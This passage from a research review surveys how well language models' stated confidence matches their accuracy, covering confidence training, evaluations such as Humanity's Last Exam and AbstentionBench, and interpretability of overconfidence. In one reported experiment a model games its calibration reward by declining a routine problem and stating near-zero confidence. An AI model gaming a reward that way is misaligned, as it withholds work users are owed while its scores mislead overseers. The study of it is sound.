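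A trained confidence score may therefore reflect how often the model was right on the unfamiliar part of its training data. If it was right on 30% of that part, the score would be about 0.3 on new unfamiliar questions, and would be well calibrated only if the model is right on about 30% of those too. This might explain the uniformly low scores on LAMBADA, but the evidence doesn't settle it, because Kang and colleagues tested on questions from the same collections they trained on. The facts in their test questions were unfamiliar to the model, but the kind of task was familiar.

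### Rewarding accurate confidence

More recent methods use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many replies and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model for an answer and a confidence *q*, and reward both together. With *z* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

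If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states confidence *q*, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*². This is highest when *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true probability as its confidence.

Under some other penalties for bad confidence, a model could score higher by being wrong on purpose. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest guess at 30% confidence would earn 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

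Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They then tested the model on six other question sets covering trivia, obscure facts, common sense, graduate science and two levels of mathematics. The comparisons included a probe (a simple predictor based on the model's internal values) and a classifier (a second full-sized model trained to predict whether the first model's answer is right).

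| Source of the score | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Six other sets: ECE | Six other sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, verbalised | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| After reward for correctness only, verbalised | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same model, with a probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Same model, with a classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| After reward for correctness and confidence, verbalised | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

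The combined reward gave the best results on the six other sets, but its ECE there was seven times the 0.03 measured on HotpotQA, the training task. A developer who tested only on HotpotQA would have missed this increase. AUROC hardly fell, from 0.69 to 0.68. On the six other sets, the combined reward beat the separate classifier mainly on AUROC (0.68 against 0.58), as their ECEs were similar.

Rewarding correctness alone did the most harm on the other sets. ECE rose there from 0.40 to 0.46, and the stated confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. ECE fell on HotpotQA, but it would fall for any model that stayed very confident while its accuracy rose from 40% to 63%.

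Damani and colleagues suggest several reasons why their method transfers better than a classifier. The model reasons about its uncertainty before stating a number, it has to keep adjusting as its accuracy improves, and it uses the same internal processing for both the answer and the confidence score. They did not test these reasons separately. When they trained on mathematics instead, the version with the best calibration on other subjects had first learned from worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty, but its accuracy on those subjects fell sharply.

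### Confidence before the answer

*Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state its confidence before it answers. During training, the model attempts each problem several times, and the target for its stated confidence, *s*, is the share of attempts that are right, *p̂*. The reward for the stated confidence is −(*s* − *p̂*)². This reward affects only the part of the reply that states the confidence, while the reward for a right answer affects only the answer.

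They trained on mathematics and tested on mathematics, code and factual questions. They compared the method with a probe and with an outside assessor, a smaller language model that learned to predict success from the question alone. In another run, they trained everything on code. The results for Qwen2.5-7B are below, with ECE first and AUROC in brackets.

| Training data and score | Mathematics | Code | Facts |
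|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence training, verbalised | 0.52 (0.61) | 0.22 (0.57) | 0.58 (0.63) |
| Mathematics: probe | 0.12 (0.84) | 0.71 (0.62) | 0.21 (0.64) |
| Mathematics: assessor | 0.24 (0.83) | 0.29 (0.55) | 0.26 (0.61) |
| Mathematics: confidence first | 0.10 (0.71) | 0.16 (0.72) | 0.26 (0.69) |
| Code: probe | 0.22 (0.66) | 0.23 (0.59) | 0.49 (0.51) |
| Code: assessor | 0.24 (0.66) | 0.08 (0.60) | 0.40 (0.55) |
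| Code: confidence first | 0.14 (0.76) | 0.09 (0.71) | 0.15 (0.76) |

The probe trained on mathematics had an ECE of 0.12 on mathematics and 0.71 on code. On code, that was far worse than asking the model for its confidence before any confidence training. Since 77% of the code answers were right, the probe must have given nearly all of them scores close to zero. The probe trained on code was badly overconfident on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, giving scores of around 0.7 to answers that were right less than 4% of the time. Because the technique can be underconfident or overconfident depending on the training set, correcting its scores requires graded answers from the new task.

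Li and colleagues think probes and assessors fail because they learn superficial patterns, such as how difficult a problem looks, from a fixed record of right and wrong answers. Their results fit that explanation but don't rule out others, such as a change in the model's internal values from one task to the next.

Their own method did better on the two kinds of question outside the training data. Across five combinations of model and training data, its AUROC on these questions was between 0.67 and 0.76, compared with 0.51 to 0.66 for the probe. Its ECE varied more, from 0.09 to 0.28, and model size didn't explain the variation. The smallest model had an ECE of 0.09 on both code and facts, the middle one had 0.28 on code, and the largest had 0.26 on facts. The method therefore keeps a modest ability to pick out wrong answers on new tasks, but it is hard to predict how closely its confidence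 scores will match its accuracy.

In the table, confidence-first training seems to rank mathematics answers less well than the probe (0.71 against 0.84), but this may be due to chance. The mathematics figure is an average of four sets, including the 2025 AIME competition, where the model solved one problem out of 30. The AUROC of 0.40 on that set depends entirely on where that one problem ranked.

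Two further experiments in the same paper show that this kind of training can easily go wrong. When the researchers trained the model for accuracy first and then for confidence alone, it learned to avoid answering, which made calibration easy because it could give very low confidence to responses that were certain to be wrong. Given a routine problem about parallel vectors, for example, it asked for more context and stated a confidence of 0.003.

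The other experiment applied a combined reward to the whole reply. On mathematics, this did as well as separate rewards (AUROC 0.74 against 0.73), so a developer who tested only on mathematics would have had no reason to choose separate rewards. On code, however, the combined reward's AUROC was 0.52, barely better than guessing, against 0.74 with separate rewards.

It is also unclear how much confidence training improves on repeated sampling, which needs no such training. Agreement among sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.69 on code and 0.75 on facts, compared with 0.74 and 0.70 for confidence-first training and 0.67 on both for Damani's reward. The main advantage of stating confidence first is that it takes only about 10 tokens, while sampling took about 1,700 for each factual question and 9,500 for each mathematics problem.

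### Repairing confidence after reinforcement learning

Xie and colleagues improved Qwen3-4B's calibration by training it to imitate correct answers, and they recommend such training as a last step after reinforcement learning. The change is clearest on trivia. When they sorted the original model's answers into ten equal groups by confidence, average confidence in each of the top six groups was 100.0%, while accuracy ranged from 45% to 94%. After the extra training, average confidence in those groups ranged from 46% to 94%, close to the accuracy in each.

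This made confidence thresholds usable. In one test, software looked up documents whenever the model's confidence was below a threshold. With the original model, moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the share of questions that triggered a search only from 25% to 31%. With the repaired model, the same change raised it from under 2% to 84%, so an operator could use the threshold to control how often the software searched.

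For tasks with free-form answers, the researchers trained the model on its own correct answers. On GSM8K, this raised accuracy from 92.5% to 94.6%, while training on the dataset's original worked solutions reduced it to 83.1%.

The experiment is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning caused the damage. Xie and colleagues say that further reward-based and preference-based training made confidence less reliable, but average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.135 after reward-based training and to 0.117 after preference-based training. They attribute this to higher accuracy. AUROC stayed about the same after reward-based training (0.809 against 0.806) and dropped to 0.785 after preference-based training. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't include a model from before the supposed harm.

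The repair also relied on 5,000 training examples from each task in the test, and the paper warns that the scores may be unreliable on unfamiliar questions.

### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models to check whether P(IK) reflects more than how hard a question looks. The models had the same design but different pretraining data. Model A was pretrained on four passes through a high-quality collection of text. Model B was pretrained on one pass through that collection and on a larger collection of lower-quality web text. Both were then trained to predict P(IK) on trivia questions.

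The useful questions are those that only one model answered correctly. There were 650 for A and 826 for B.

| Which model answered correctly | Average P(IK) from A | Average P(IK) from B |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| B alone | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher P(IK) scores to the group of questions it could answer itself, whereas both would favor the same group if P(IK) measured only general difficulty. The score therefore contains some information about the individual model. But the differences between the groups are small, at 0.055 for A and 0.068 for B. A score based fully on self-knowledge would be high for the questions the model could answer and low for the other group.

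The researchers also trained each model to predict the other's successes. B predicted its own successes better than A did (AUROC 0.872 versus 0.846), but the two models predicted A's successes equally well (0.863), so the results are only weak support for self-knowledge.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) returned to the question with newer models. Before attempting a problem, each model chooses whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system, instead of stating a graded confidence. The paper uses macro-F1, which scores how accurately the model makes each choice and averages the two scores. A perfect model gets 1, and one that always attempts the problem gets at most 0.5.

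The original model attempted each problem five times to set the training target. It was counted as able to solve a mathematics problem if it succeeded at least once, and a multiple-choice science question, where guessing is easier, if it succeeded at least three times. Reinforcement learning then rewarded choices that matched this target.

Training models to copy the correct choices directly often destroyed much of the ability they were supposed to assess. Across six models, this training left on average 34% of the original performance on mathematics and 20% on science, while reinforcement learning kept about 100%. Any method that changes a model's weights faces this problem, because a score fitted to the old model may be wrong for the new one. Yang and colleagues dealt with it by measuring each model's ability again after training.

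A Qwen3-4B model trained on science with reinforcement learning scored 0.78 on mathematics, close to the 0.80 of one trained on mathematics. The model trained on mathematics scored only 0.51 on science, against 0.64 for the one trained on science. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B transferred better from mathematics to science, scoring 0.63 against 0.67 when trained on science. On 722 Python problems, training on one of the other subjects raised the smaller model's score from 0.36 to as much as 0.64 and the larger model's from 0.41 to as much as 0.63. The starting scores are low because the untrained models attempted every problem. The trained models still attempted 83% to 92% of the problems, although a single attempt succeeded only 57% to 68% of the time.

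To test for self-knowledge, the researchers measured how often each Qwen model and OLMoE, a small model from another family, solved the Python problems. A Qwen model's choices of which problems to attempt correlated with its own success rate after controlling for OLMoE's (0.22 to 0.32), but had almost no correlation with OLMoE's after controlling for its own (0.04 to 0.09). The choices also scored 0.05 to 0.06 higher than a rule that skipped the same number of problems but selected those OLMoE solved least often.

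This supports the earlier finding of some self-knowledge, but OLMoE may not be a good enough measure of difficulty. A problem could be easy for most models of Qwen's strength and still too hard for OLMoE. If a Qwen model's confidence were higher on such problems, that would look like self-knowledge even if it only reflected how easy they are for models of that strength. A pair of models closer in ability, like Kadavath's, makes a stricter test.

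The mathematics test combined GSM8K, the harder MATH500 and the much harder AIME. Yang and colleagues shuffled each model's choices among the problems within each set, which preserved only each set's overall rate. Shuffling reduced the scores by 3 to 10 points from their original range of 0.75 to 0.89. This suggests that most of the performance came from a general sense of difficulty, which distinguished one set from another, and a smaller part from telling apart the problems within a set.

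### How unfamiliar the test questions were

The test questions in these experiments were, at best, new to the confidence training but not to the underlying language model. In Kadavath's experiment, for example, about 10% of the pretraining data was code.

The test tasks differ most from the confidence-training tasks in Kadavath's work, which goes from trivia to arithmetic and code, and in Li's, which goes from mathematics or code to obscure facts. The usual cause of a wrong answer also changes, since errors in mathematics and code come from slips in reasoning and errors on factual questions come from missing knowledge. Damani's test sets vary in how far they are from the training data. TriviaQA asks for the same sort of facts as HotpotQA without supplying paragraphs, while the mathematics problems are much less similar, and the average over six sets doesn't show the result on each. Yang's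 change from mathematics to science is smaller than it sounds, because the science questions include physics and chemistry, which often involve calculation. Lin, Hilton and Evans stayed within mathematics, Kang and colleagues changed the facts but not the task, and Xie and colleagues did not test on new tasks.

Nearly all the questions in these tests require a short answer or a program that software can mark automatically, because the training methods need a right answer to compare with. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out summaries, conversation and other work where correctness is a matter of judgement. The recent experiments used open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and it isn't known whether the same training would transfer better in the largest commercial systems.

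None of these methods transfers reliably enough for a confidence threshold set on one task to be used on another. The best trained scores keep an AUROC of about 0.7 on new subjects, so in roughly three out of ten pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong answer gets the higher score. That is good enough to decide which answers a person should check first. An operator who wants to leave answers above a threshold unchecked also needs to know their error rate, which requires graded answers from the new task.

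## Tests of finished models on obscure, very hard and unanswerable questions

Most people who rely on a language model's confidence scores use the model as its developer released it. The tests below do too, varying the questions but not the model. Outsiders can therefore test large commercial systems that they can't retrain, but they usually don't know how closely the test questions resemble the training data.

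### Very hard questions

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, about two fifths of them in mathematics. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released it in January 2025, when leading models were scoring close to full marks on older tests. According to Scale Labs' public results page, *Humanity's Last Exam*, experts submitted more than 70,000 questions. The organisers sent a question to human reviewers only if several leading models got it wrong or, for multiple choice, did no better than chance.

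The prompt asks each model for an explanation, an answer and a confidence score between 0% and 100%, in a format that the UK government's evaluation page, *Humanity's Last Exam*, reproduces. OpenAI's o3-mini then compares the answer with the official one. Finally, software sorts the answers by confidence, puts them into groups of about 100, and computes a root-mean-square calibration error:

$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr)^2}$$

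RMS calibration error is like ECE, but it squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. It is never lower than ECE on the same groups, and is often close to it. For gaps of 0.45 on 60 answers and 0.30 on 40, ECE is 0.390 and the RMS error is 0.397. Neither measures how often the model is wrong. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always states 0% confidence has no calibration error if all its answers are wrong, and an error of 100% if they are all right.

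At launch, the models gave wrong answers to nearly all the questions, almost always with high confidence. GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the questions correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8%, according to an article from the University of Sydney (2026). Scale Labs reports that calibration errors were generally above 80%. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the test, concluded that models' confidence does not show when a question is beyond their ability. The selection of questions somewhat exaggerates this overconfidence. The organisers kept only questions that leading models had failed, which guaranteed accuracy near zero and meant that almost any stated confidence counted as error. Even a model whose confidence was well calibrated on hard questions in general would look overconfident on a set that excluded the ones it had answered correctly.

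Newer models do much better. The table combines Scale's figures with model names from two versions of an encyclopedia entry, *Humanity's Last Exam*, one with data from May 2026 and an earlier one from February.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 2.7 | 89 | 92 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 91 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4 | 46 | 80 |
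| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 83 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 50 | 91 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 97 |

Calibration error can fall because a model states less confidence or because it gets more answers right, and the last column helps to separate the two. If a model is overconfident almost everywhere, its error is close to its average confidence minus its accuracy, so accuracy plus error is roughly its average confidence (strictly, an upper limit on it). In Scale's full table of 55 entries, the 22 models with accuracy below 10% have errors between 69 and 89, while the models above 30% have errors between 20 and 57. Yet the sum averages 86 in both groups. On this rough estimate, the accurate models state about as much confidence as the weak ones, and their error is lower mainly because more of their answers are right. Their confidence may be a little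 lower too, since the sum overstates confidence by more when the gap between confidence and accuracy varies more from one group of answers to another.

Individual models differ greatly from this average. The second entry in Scale's table has an accuracy of 46.5% and an error of 20, so its average confidence is at most 67%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is almost as accurate but has an error of 51, which is possible only if it stated near-certainty on most questions. The leading entry has an accuracy of 54.8% and an error of 39. Developers can evidently raise accuracy without improving confidence scores, though at least one has improved both.

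Part of the remaining error comes from the test itself. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions, passing 668 unchanged, correcting 1,143 and leaving 689 undecided. On the text-only questions whose wording or official answer they corrected, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28. Over the full text-only set, calibration error fell from 45 to 36 for GPT-5.2 and from 40 to 32 for Claude Opus 4.6. The models' confidence barely changed, so the apparent overconfidence was often a correct answer marked wrong. Experts made the final decisions, but leading models helped to check the answers and suggest repairs, so the corrected answers may still lean towards what models tend to say.

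This test will become less informative about models' confidence as their accuracy rises further. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 80.2% on HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions that the organisers released in September 2026. A model with that accuracy would have a calibration error of only about 20 percentage points if it gave every answer a confidence of 100%.

Developers could publish calibration figures with little extra work. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, who found no calibration results in the nine model reports they reviewed, note that most of the tests in those reports already mark each answer right or wrong, so only a confidence score for each answer is missing. They want every leaderboard to include a calibration column, and reviewers to treat its absence like missing training settings. Scale's table has the column, but it is blank for two entries, including the recent Claude Sonnet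 5.5.

### Obscure facts and reasoning training

A model can work towards the answer to a hard mathematics problem, but it can't work out a minor botanist's birthplace if it never learned it. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested verbalised confidence on both kinds of question. For obscure facts, they used SimpleQA, which has short questions with one answer each, and FreshQA, which covers changing facts and includes questions with false premises. For reasoning, they used AIME problems, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles.

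They compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering. Some of the reasoning models had learned by imitating a stronger model's reasoning. Others had received further training through reinforcement learning on mathematics or code.

| Model | AIME: accuracy | AIME: ECE | AIME: AUROC | SimpleQA: accuracy | SimpleQA: ECE | SimpleQA: AUROC |
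|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (chat) | 10% | 0.75 | 0.70 | 5% | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (imitation) | 66% | 0.24 | 0.81 | 7% | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Skywork-32B (imitation, then reinforcement) | 51% | 0.18 | 0.93 | 7% | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (chat) | 23% | 0.57 | 0.80 | 21% | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reinforcement) | 68% | 0.14 | 0.94 | 30% | 0.32 | 0.71 |

On AIME, the reasoning models were far better calibrated. Most of the first drop in ECE, from 0.75 to 0.24, again reflects higher accuracy, with confidence about as high as before. But AUROC also rose, from 0.70 to 0.93 for the 32-billion-parameter models, which is harder to explain by accuracy. Skywork was also less accurate than the model it was built on but had a lower ECE, so its average confidence must have fallen. The improvement extended beyond the subject used in reinforcement learning, since a model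 trained this way on code had lower ECE on mathematics, science and logic puzzles.

On SimpleQA, the smaller models showed almost none of this. Their AUROC stayed just above 0.6, and imitation training increased their ECE. Reinforcement learning reversed that increase at 32 billion parameters, but at 14 billion ECE fell only from 0.72 to 0.71, still well above the chat model's 0.63. DeepSeek-R1 had a lower ECE than DeepSeek-V3 (0.32 compared with 0.52), but R1 is not a direct continuation of V3, so other differences between them may have contributed. R1's ECE also depended on how the researchers asked for its confidence. It was 0.55 when they asked in a separate message after the answer.

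The contrast may arise because a failed attempt at a mathematics problem leaves traces, such as dead ends and conflicting results, while a false memory of a botanist's birthplace might leave none. On the science questions, accuracy and stated confidence were both lower when chains of reasoning were longer, most clearly for R1.

Reasoning models also declined to answer much less often than chat models. Across the two sets of factual questions, the 14-billion-parameter chat model left 1,136 unanswered, while its reasoning counterparts left 102 and 103. At 32 billion parameters, the number fell from 2,492 to 76 and 63, and for DeepSeek it fell from 480 to 81 with R1. On questions that only the reasoning models attempted, the smaller ones were right 2% to 4% of the time, with an average stated confidence of about 70%, and R1 was right 11% of the time.

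Two features of the design make it doubtful that reasoning training caused the drop in declined questions. The smaller reasoning models started from versions without the chat training that the ordinary models had received. Models may learn to say "I don't know" during chat training, so these models may never have learned to decline questions. The prompt also asked for the model's "best guess", so a model that always answered was following instructions. That instruction doesn't explain the confidence scores, however, because a model could guess and still report 5% confidence.

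Zeng and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison by OpenAI researchers, in which o1 declined more factual questions than GPT-4o and was better calibrated. Reasoning training therefore does not always reduce refusals. Most of the models in Zeng's tests date from late 2024 or early 2025. The evidence on newer models is more about guessing than calibration. In the 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues, for example, four leading models too rarely declined to answer.

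### Questions with no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models decline to answer when they should. It combines 20 collections of questions, including some with unknown answers, false premises or missing necessary information. Among the 20 leading models tested, larger ones did little better than small ones. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects such training concentrates on. A carefully written system prompt increased abstention but did not solve the problem.

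This result and the finding that reasoning training improves calibration in the same subjects can both be true, because they concern different questions. Zeng's reasoning tests contain only problems with a right answer, and on the factual questions the researchers left every declined question out of the calibration figures. Suppose a model faces 100 solvable and 100 unsolvable mathematics problems, answers all the solvable ones, and states 90% confidence whenever it answers. If reasoning training raises the number of solvable problems it gets right from 50 to 85, ECE on those problems falls from 0.40 to 0.05. Over the same training, the number of unsolvable problems it answers with 90% confidence could rise from 40 to 70.

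Training that rewards right answers could produce both changes. It gives a model practice at finding solutions and judging whether they are correct. But if every training problem has a solution, the model is never rewarded for reporting that there isn't one. Kalai and colleagues describe the same incentive to guess, which here applies to questions where no guess can be right.

Zhai and colleagues compared each model's confidence on defectively worded questions from Humanity's Last Exam before and after the wording was repaired. Some of these questions had left out a necessary condition or contradicted themselves, and others had only garbled notation. Every model was more confident after the repair, by between 2 and 11 percentage points. This difference is in the right direction but far too small to use as a warning, since a score that falls from 85% to 80% on a question with no determinate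 answer would still pass most thresholds.

### Judging between two solutions

Among recent tests, *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (Woo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the weakest link between confidence and correctness. It tested 13 models: eleven open ones with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one with 32 billion, and the commercial Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each model wrote two solutions to a problem, chose the better one and gave its confidence in the choice. Three other language models voted on which solution was better, and the choice counted as right if it matched the majority.

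Across 17,420 choices on questions about mathematics, common sense and popular misconceptions, the models' average confidence was only 0.5 percentage points higher for right choices than for wrong ones. In 21 of the 52 combinations of model and question set, the models were more confident when wrong. The gap was still only 0.8 percentage points in the cases where all three judges agreed. In those cases, 38% of the choices made with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

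These figures measure confidence in a choice between two solutions, so they don't show that confidence in a single answer is uninformative. Both solutions may be correct, or wrong in the same way, and then which is "better" is partly a matter of taste. All three judges agreed in only 53% to 75% of cases. Most of the models chose barely better than chance, so there was little knowledge for a confidence score to reflect. Similar verbalised scores reached AUROCs above 0.9 in Zeng's tests, where software compared one answer with a known solution. The figures for choosing between solutions are more relevant to systems in which a model writes several drafts and picks one, and someone checks the choice only if confidence is low.

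A model's rank also depended on whether the researchers pooled all the questions or looked at each category, such as algebra or geometry, separately. JiuZhang3.0-7B, a small mathematics model, had the best pooled ECE, at 0.199. About 54% of its choices had a confidence near 0.50 and were right 49% of the time, so they were well calibrated. Another 44% had a confidence near 0.985 but were right only 58% of the time. The first group lowered the model's average calibration error despite the second group's overconfidence.

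The alternative measure counts the categories in which accuracy reaches a threshold *γ* and the gap between average confidence and accuracy stays within a tolerance *τ*. It combines the counts over many pairs of values with *γ* > *τ* + 0.5. On this measure JiuZhang scored 0.019 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 0.209, although Qwen's pooled ECE was worse, at 0.260. The ranking reverses partly because the measure requires high accuracy as well as a small gap. A model that guessed at random on two-option questions and always reported 50% confidence would be perfectly calibrated but score zero. An operator who needs a group of answers that can go through unchecked would still want to know whether any category has both high accuracy and a small gap, which pooled ECE doesn't show.

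### Whether "probably" keeps one meaning

Many users never see a confidence score, only phrases like "I think" or "it is likely that", which are useful only if a model uses them consistently. People might learn over time that a certain model's "probably" means about a 70% chance of being right, but that doesn't help them if it means 70% on history questions and 45% on law. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, May 2026) tested this consistency in 13 models on 11 question sets.

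The researchers told each model to express doubt with at most one hedging phrase per sentence. To estimate how sure the model was of a sentence, they sampled more replies to the same question and measured the share that did not contradict the sentence. They defined a phrase's meaning, for one model and one question set, as the average of this share over all sentences containing the phrase. They then used that average to predict the share for new sentences.

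The predictions were off by 0.08 to 0.16 within a question set and by 0.12 to 0.29 when applied to a different set. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so a phrase that meant 70% agreement on one task could easily mean 45% or 95% on another. For most models, the same phrase went with less agreement on question sets where the model was less accurate (the correlation was 0.63 for GPT-5). A reader who learned what "probably" means on easy questions would therefore trust it too much on hard ones.

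Gemini 3.1 Pro looks much steadier, with errors of 0.08 within a set and 0.12 across sets, but its phrases also differed very little from one another in meaning. If a model's "certainly" and "perhaps" both go with about 90% agreement, their meanings are stable, but a reader can't use them to tell more confident answers from less confident ones. Gemini's ordering of the phrases from least to most sure was also only weakly consistent across tasks (a rank correlation of 0.32).

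Most other models kept the order better, with correlations of 0.68 or more. Much of that came from the difference between sentences with a hedge and sentences without one. When Liu and Cohan left out the sentences without a hedge, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For these models, any hedge can be taken as a sign of doubt, but the choice of hedge is a weak guide to how much doubt there is. The correlations measure only whether a model is consistent with itself, not whether its answers are right.

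### Hard or merely unfamiliar

None of these tests can show that unfamiliarity makes confidence scores unreliable, because the unfamiliar questions are also the ones that models get wrong. If a model states about 80% confidence on every question, its scores will look reasonable on easy material and far too high on SimpleQA, whether the SimpleQA questions are unfamiliar or just hard.

Comparing question sets on which a model is about equally accurate helps show how much of its poor calibration is due to difficulty. DeepSeek-V3 correctly answered 49% of graduate-level science questions, 50% of logic puzzles and 52% of FreshQA's questions about changing facts. Its expected calibration error on the three sets was 0.35, 0.39 and 0.36. Qwen2.5-32B failed at least 90% of both AIME problems and SimpleQA questions, but it was even more overconfident on AIME, whose type of problem is widely published,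 than on SimpleQA's obscure facts. For these two chat models, a low success rate is enough to account for the poor calibration.

DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, was right on 54% of FreshQA and 60% of SuperGPQA, a broad set of graduate-level questions, but its ECE was 0.30 on FreshQA and 0.16 on SuperGPQA. That gap is larger than one would expect from the accuracies alone. Unfamiliar facts might be the cause, but so might FreshQA's false premises, or the fact that its questions give the model less to reason about.

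Questions about invented entities would be sure to be unfamiliar, but they have no right answers, so they can't be used to measure discrimination. A cleaner test would use real questions of the same kind and difficulty, half of them with answers that date from after the model's training ended. It would also have to match accuracy between the two halves, since a model will usually do worse on events it can't have read about.

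## Evidence from inside the model

When a model gives a wrong answer with 90% confidence, its output can't show whether the model had no internal sign of doubt or had one that the score didn't reflect. In the first case only new knowledge or a document search would help, while in the second a better way of reading or training the score might be enough.

Interpretability researchers study what internal activity causes a model to state high or low confidence. Each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers compare the activations behind high and low confidence and look for a pattern that separates them, often a single direction in the space of possible activations. They then strengthen, weaken or replace that pattern to see whether the stated confidence changes. This second step is needed because a model can contain information that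 it doesn't use. For example, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) describes several tokens where a model's confidence could be read from its activations, but changing those activations had no effect on the confidence it stated.

### The components that write the number

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, researchers at the University of Virginia looked for the parts of a model that push its stated confidence too high. They studied Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA (short factual questions, many about little-known subjects), NQOpen (questions people typed into Google) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects). Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99.

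For questions that a model got wrong, the researchers made a second copy of the conversation with the true answer in place of the model's own. They measured the model's preference for high ratings from its logits, the raw scores that it converts into token probabilities:

$$S = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{c \in H} \ell_c - \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{c \in L} \ell_c$$

Here *ℓ*<sub>c</sub> is the logit for the rating *c*, *H* is a set of six high ratings from 70 to 99, and *L* is a set of six low ones from 0 to 30. The researchers kept only the conversations in which *S* fell sharply when they replaced the model's wrong answer with the true one. In these, the model had been confident in its wrong answer and lost that confidence after the replacement.

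They then estimated how much each connection inside the model contributed to the drop. In Qwen, nearly all of the most important components were in layers 24 to 35 of 36, and eight of the top ten for PopQA were also in the top ten for both other question sets. Cutting the 3,000 strongest connections, less than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings in both models on PopQA and NQOpen.

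A control experiment tested whether these components respond to the truth of an answer. The researchers replaced wrong answers, such as Qwen's "architect" for Henry Feilden's occupation, with four kinds of substitute.

| Substitute | Example | Average change in *S* | Top-ten components shared with the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | politician | −8.50 | 10 |
| True answer, reworded | political leader | −8.24 | 9 |
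| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 | 7 |

A plausible wrong answer lowered confidence almost as much as the true one. The paper concludes that the confidence score depends on the answer the model has committed to and hardly at all on whether it is true.

If everything Qwen has learned points to "architect", even a score that faithfully reflected its knowledge would fall for both "politician" and "priest". No score computed from the model's knowledge could detect truth where that knowledge is mistaken. But a faithful score should have fallen much further for "board game" than for "priest", and the small difference suggests that the evaluation is crude. The researchers also set aside conversations in which the true answer raised confidence. When they ran the same search on those, the ten leading components were completely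 different, so the model may have other components that respond to truth at least some of the time.

The researchers changed the overconfident components by subtracting a fraction of their average "overconfident" activity while the model rated its answers, this time on all the questions. The table gives ECE before the change and with the best fraction they tried.

| Question set | Qwen: before | Qwen: after | Llama: before | Llama: after |
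|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.492 | 0.111 | 0.570 | 0.020 |
| NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.103 | 0.507 | 0.088 |
| MMLU | 0.281 | 0.188 | 0.171 | 0.074 |

These large improvements confirm that the components help produce the confidence rating, but they are weaker evidence that the rating became more useful. For Llama on PopQA, raising the strength from 0.5 to 0.6 cut ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161, which suggests that the ratings became more uniform and worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A standard correction of the finished ratings, fitted to graded answers from half of each question set, reached a lower ECE than the paper's method in all four cases where the paper compared them. The paper presents its method as a complement to such corrections and as further evidence about the mechanism.

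### An evaluation made before anyone asks for it

Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a more favourable view of stated confidence. They worked mainly with their company's Gemma 3 27B and asked it to rate its answers to trivia questions by choosing one of several confidence classes. They wanted to know whether the model computes its confidence when asked for a rating or has already computed it by then.

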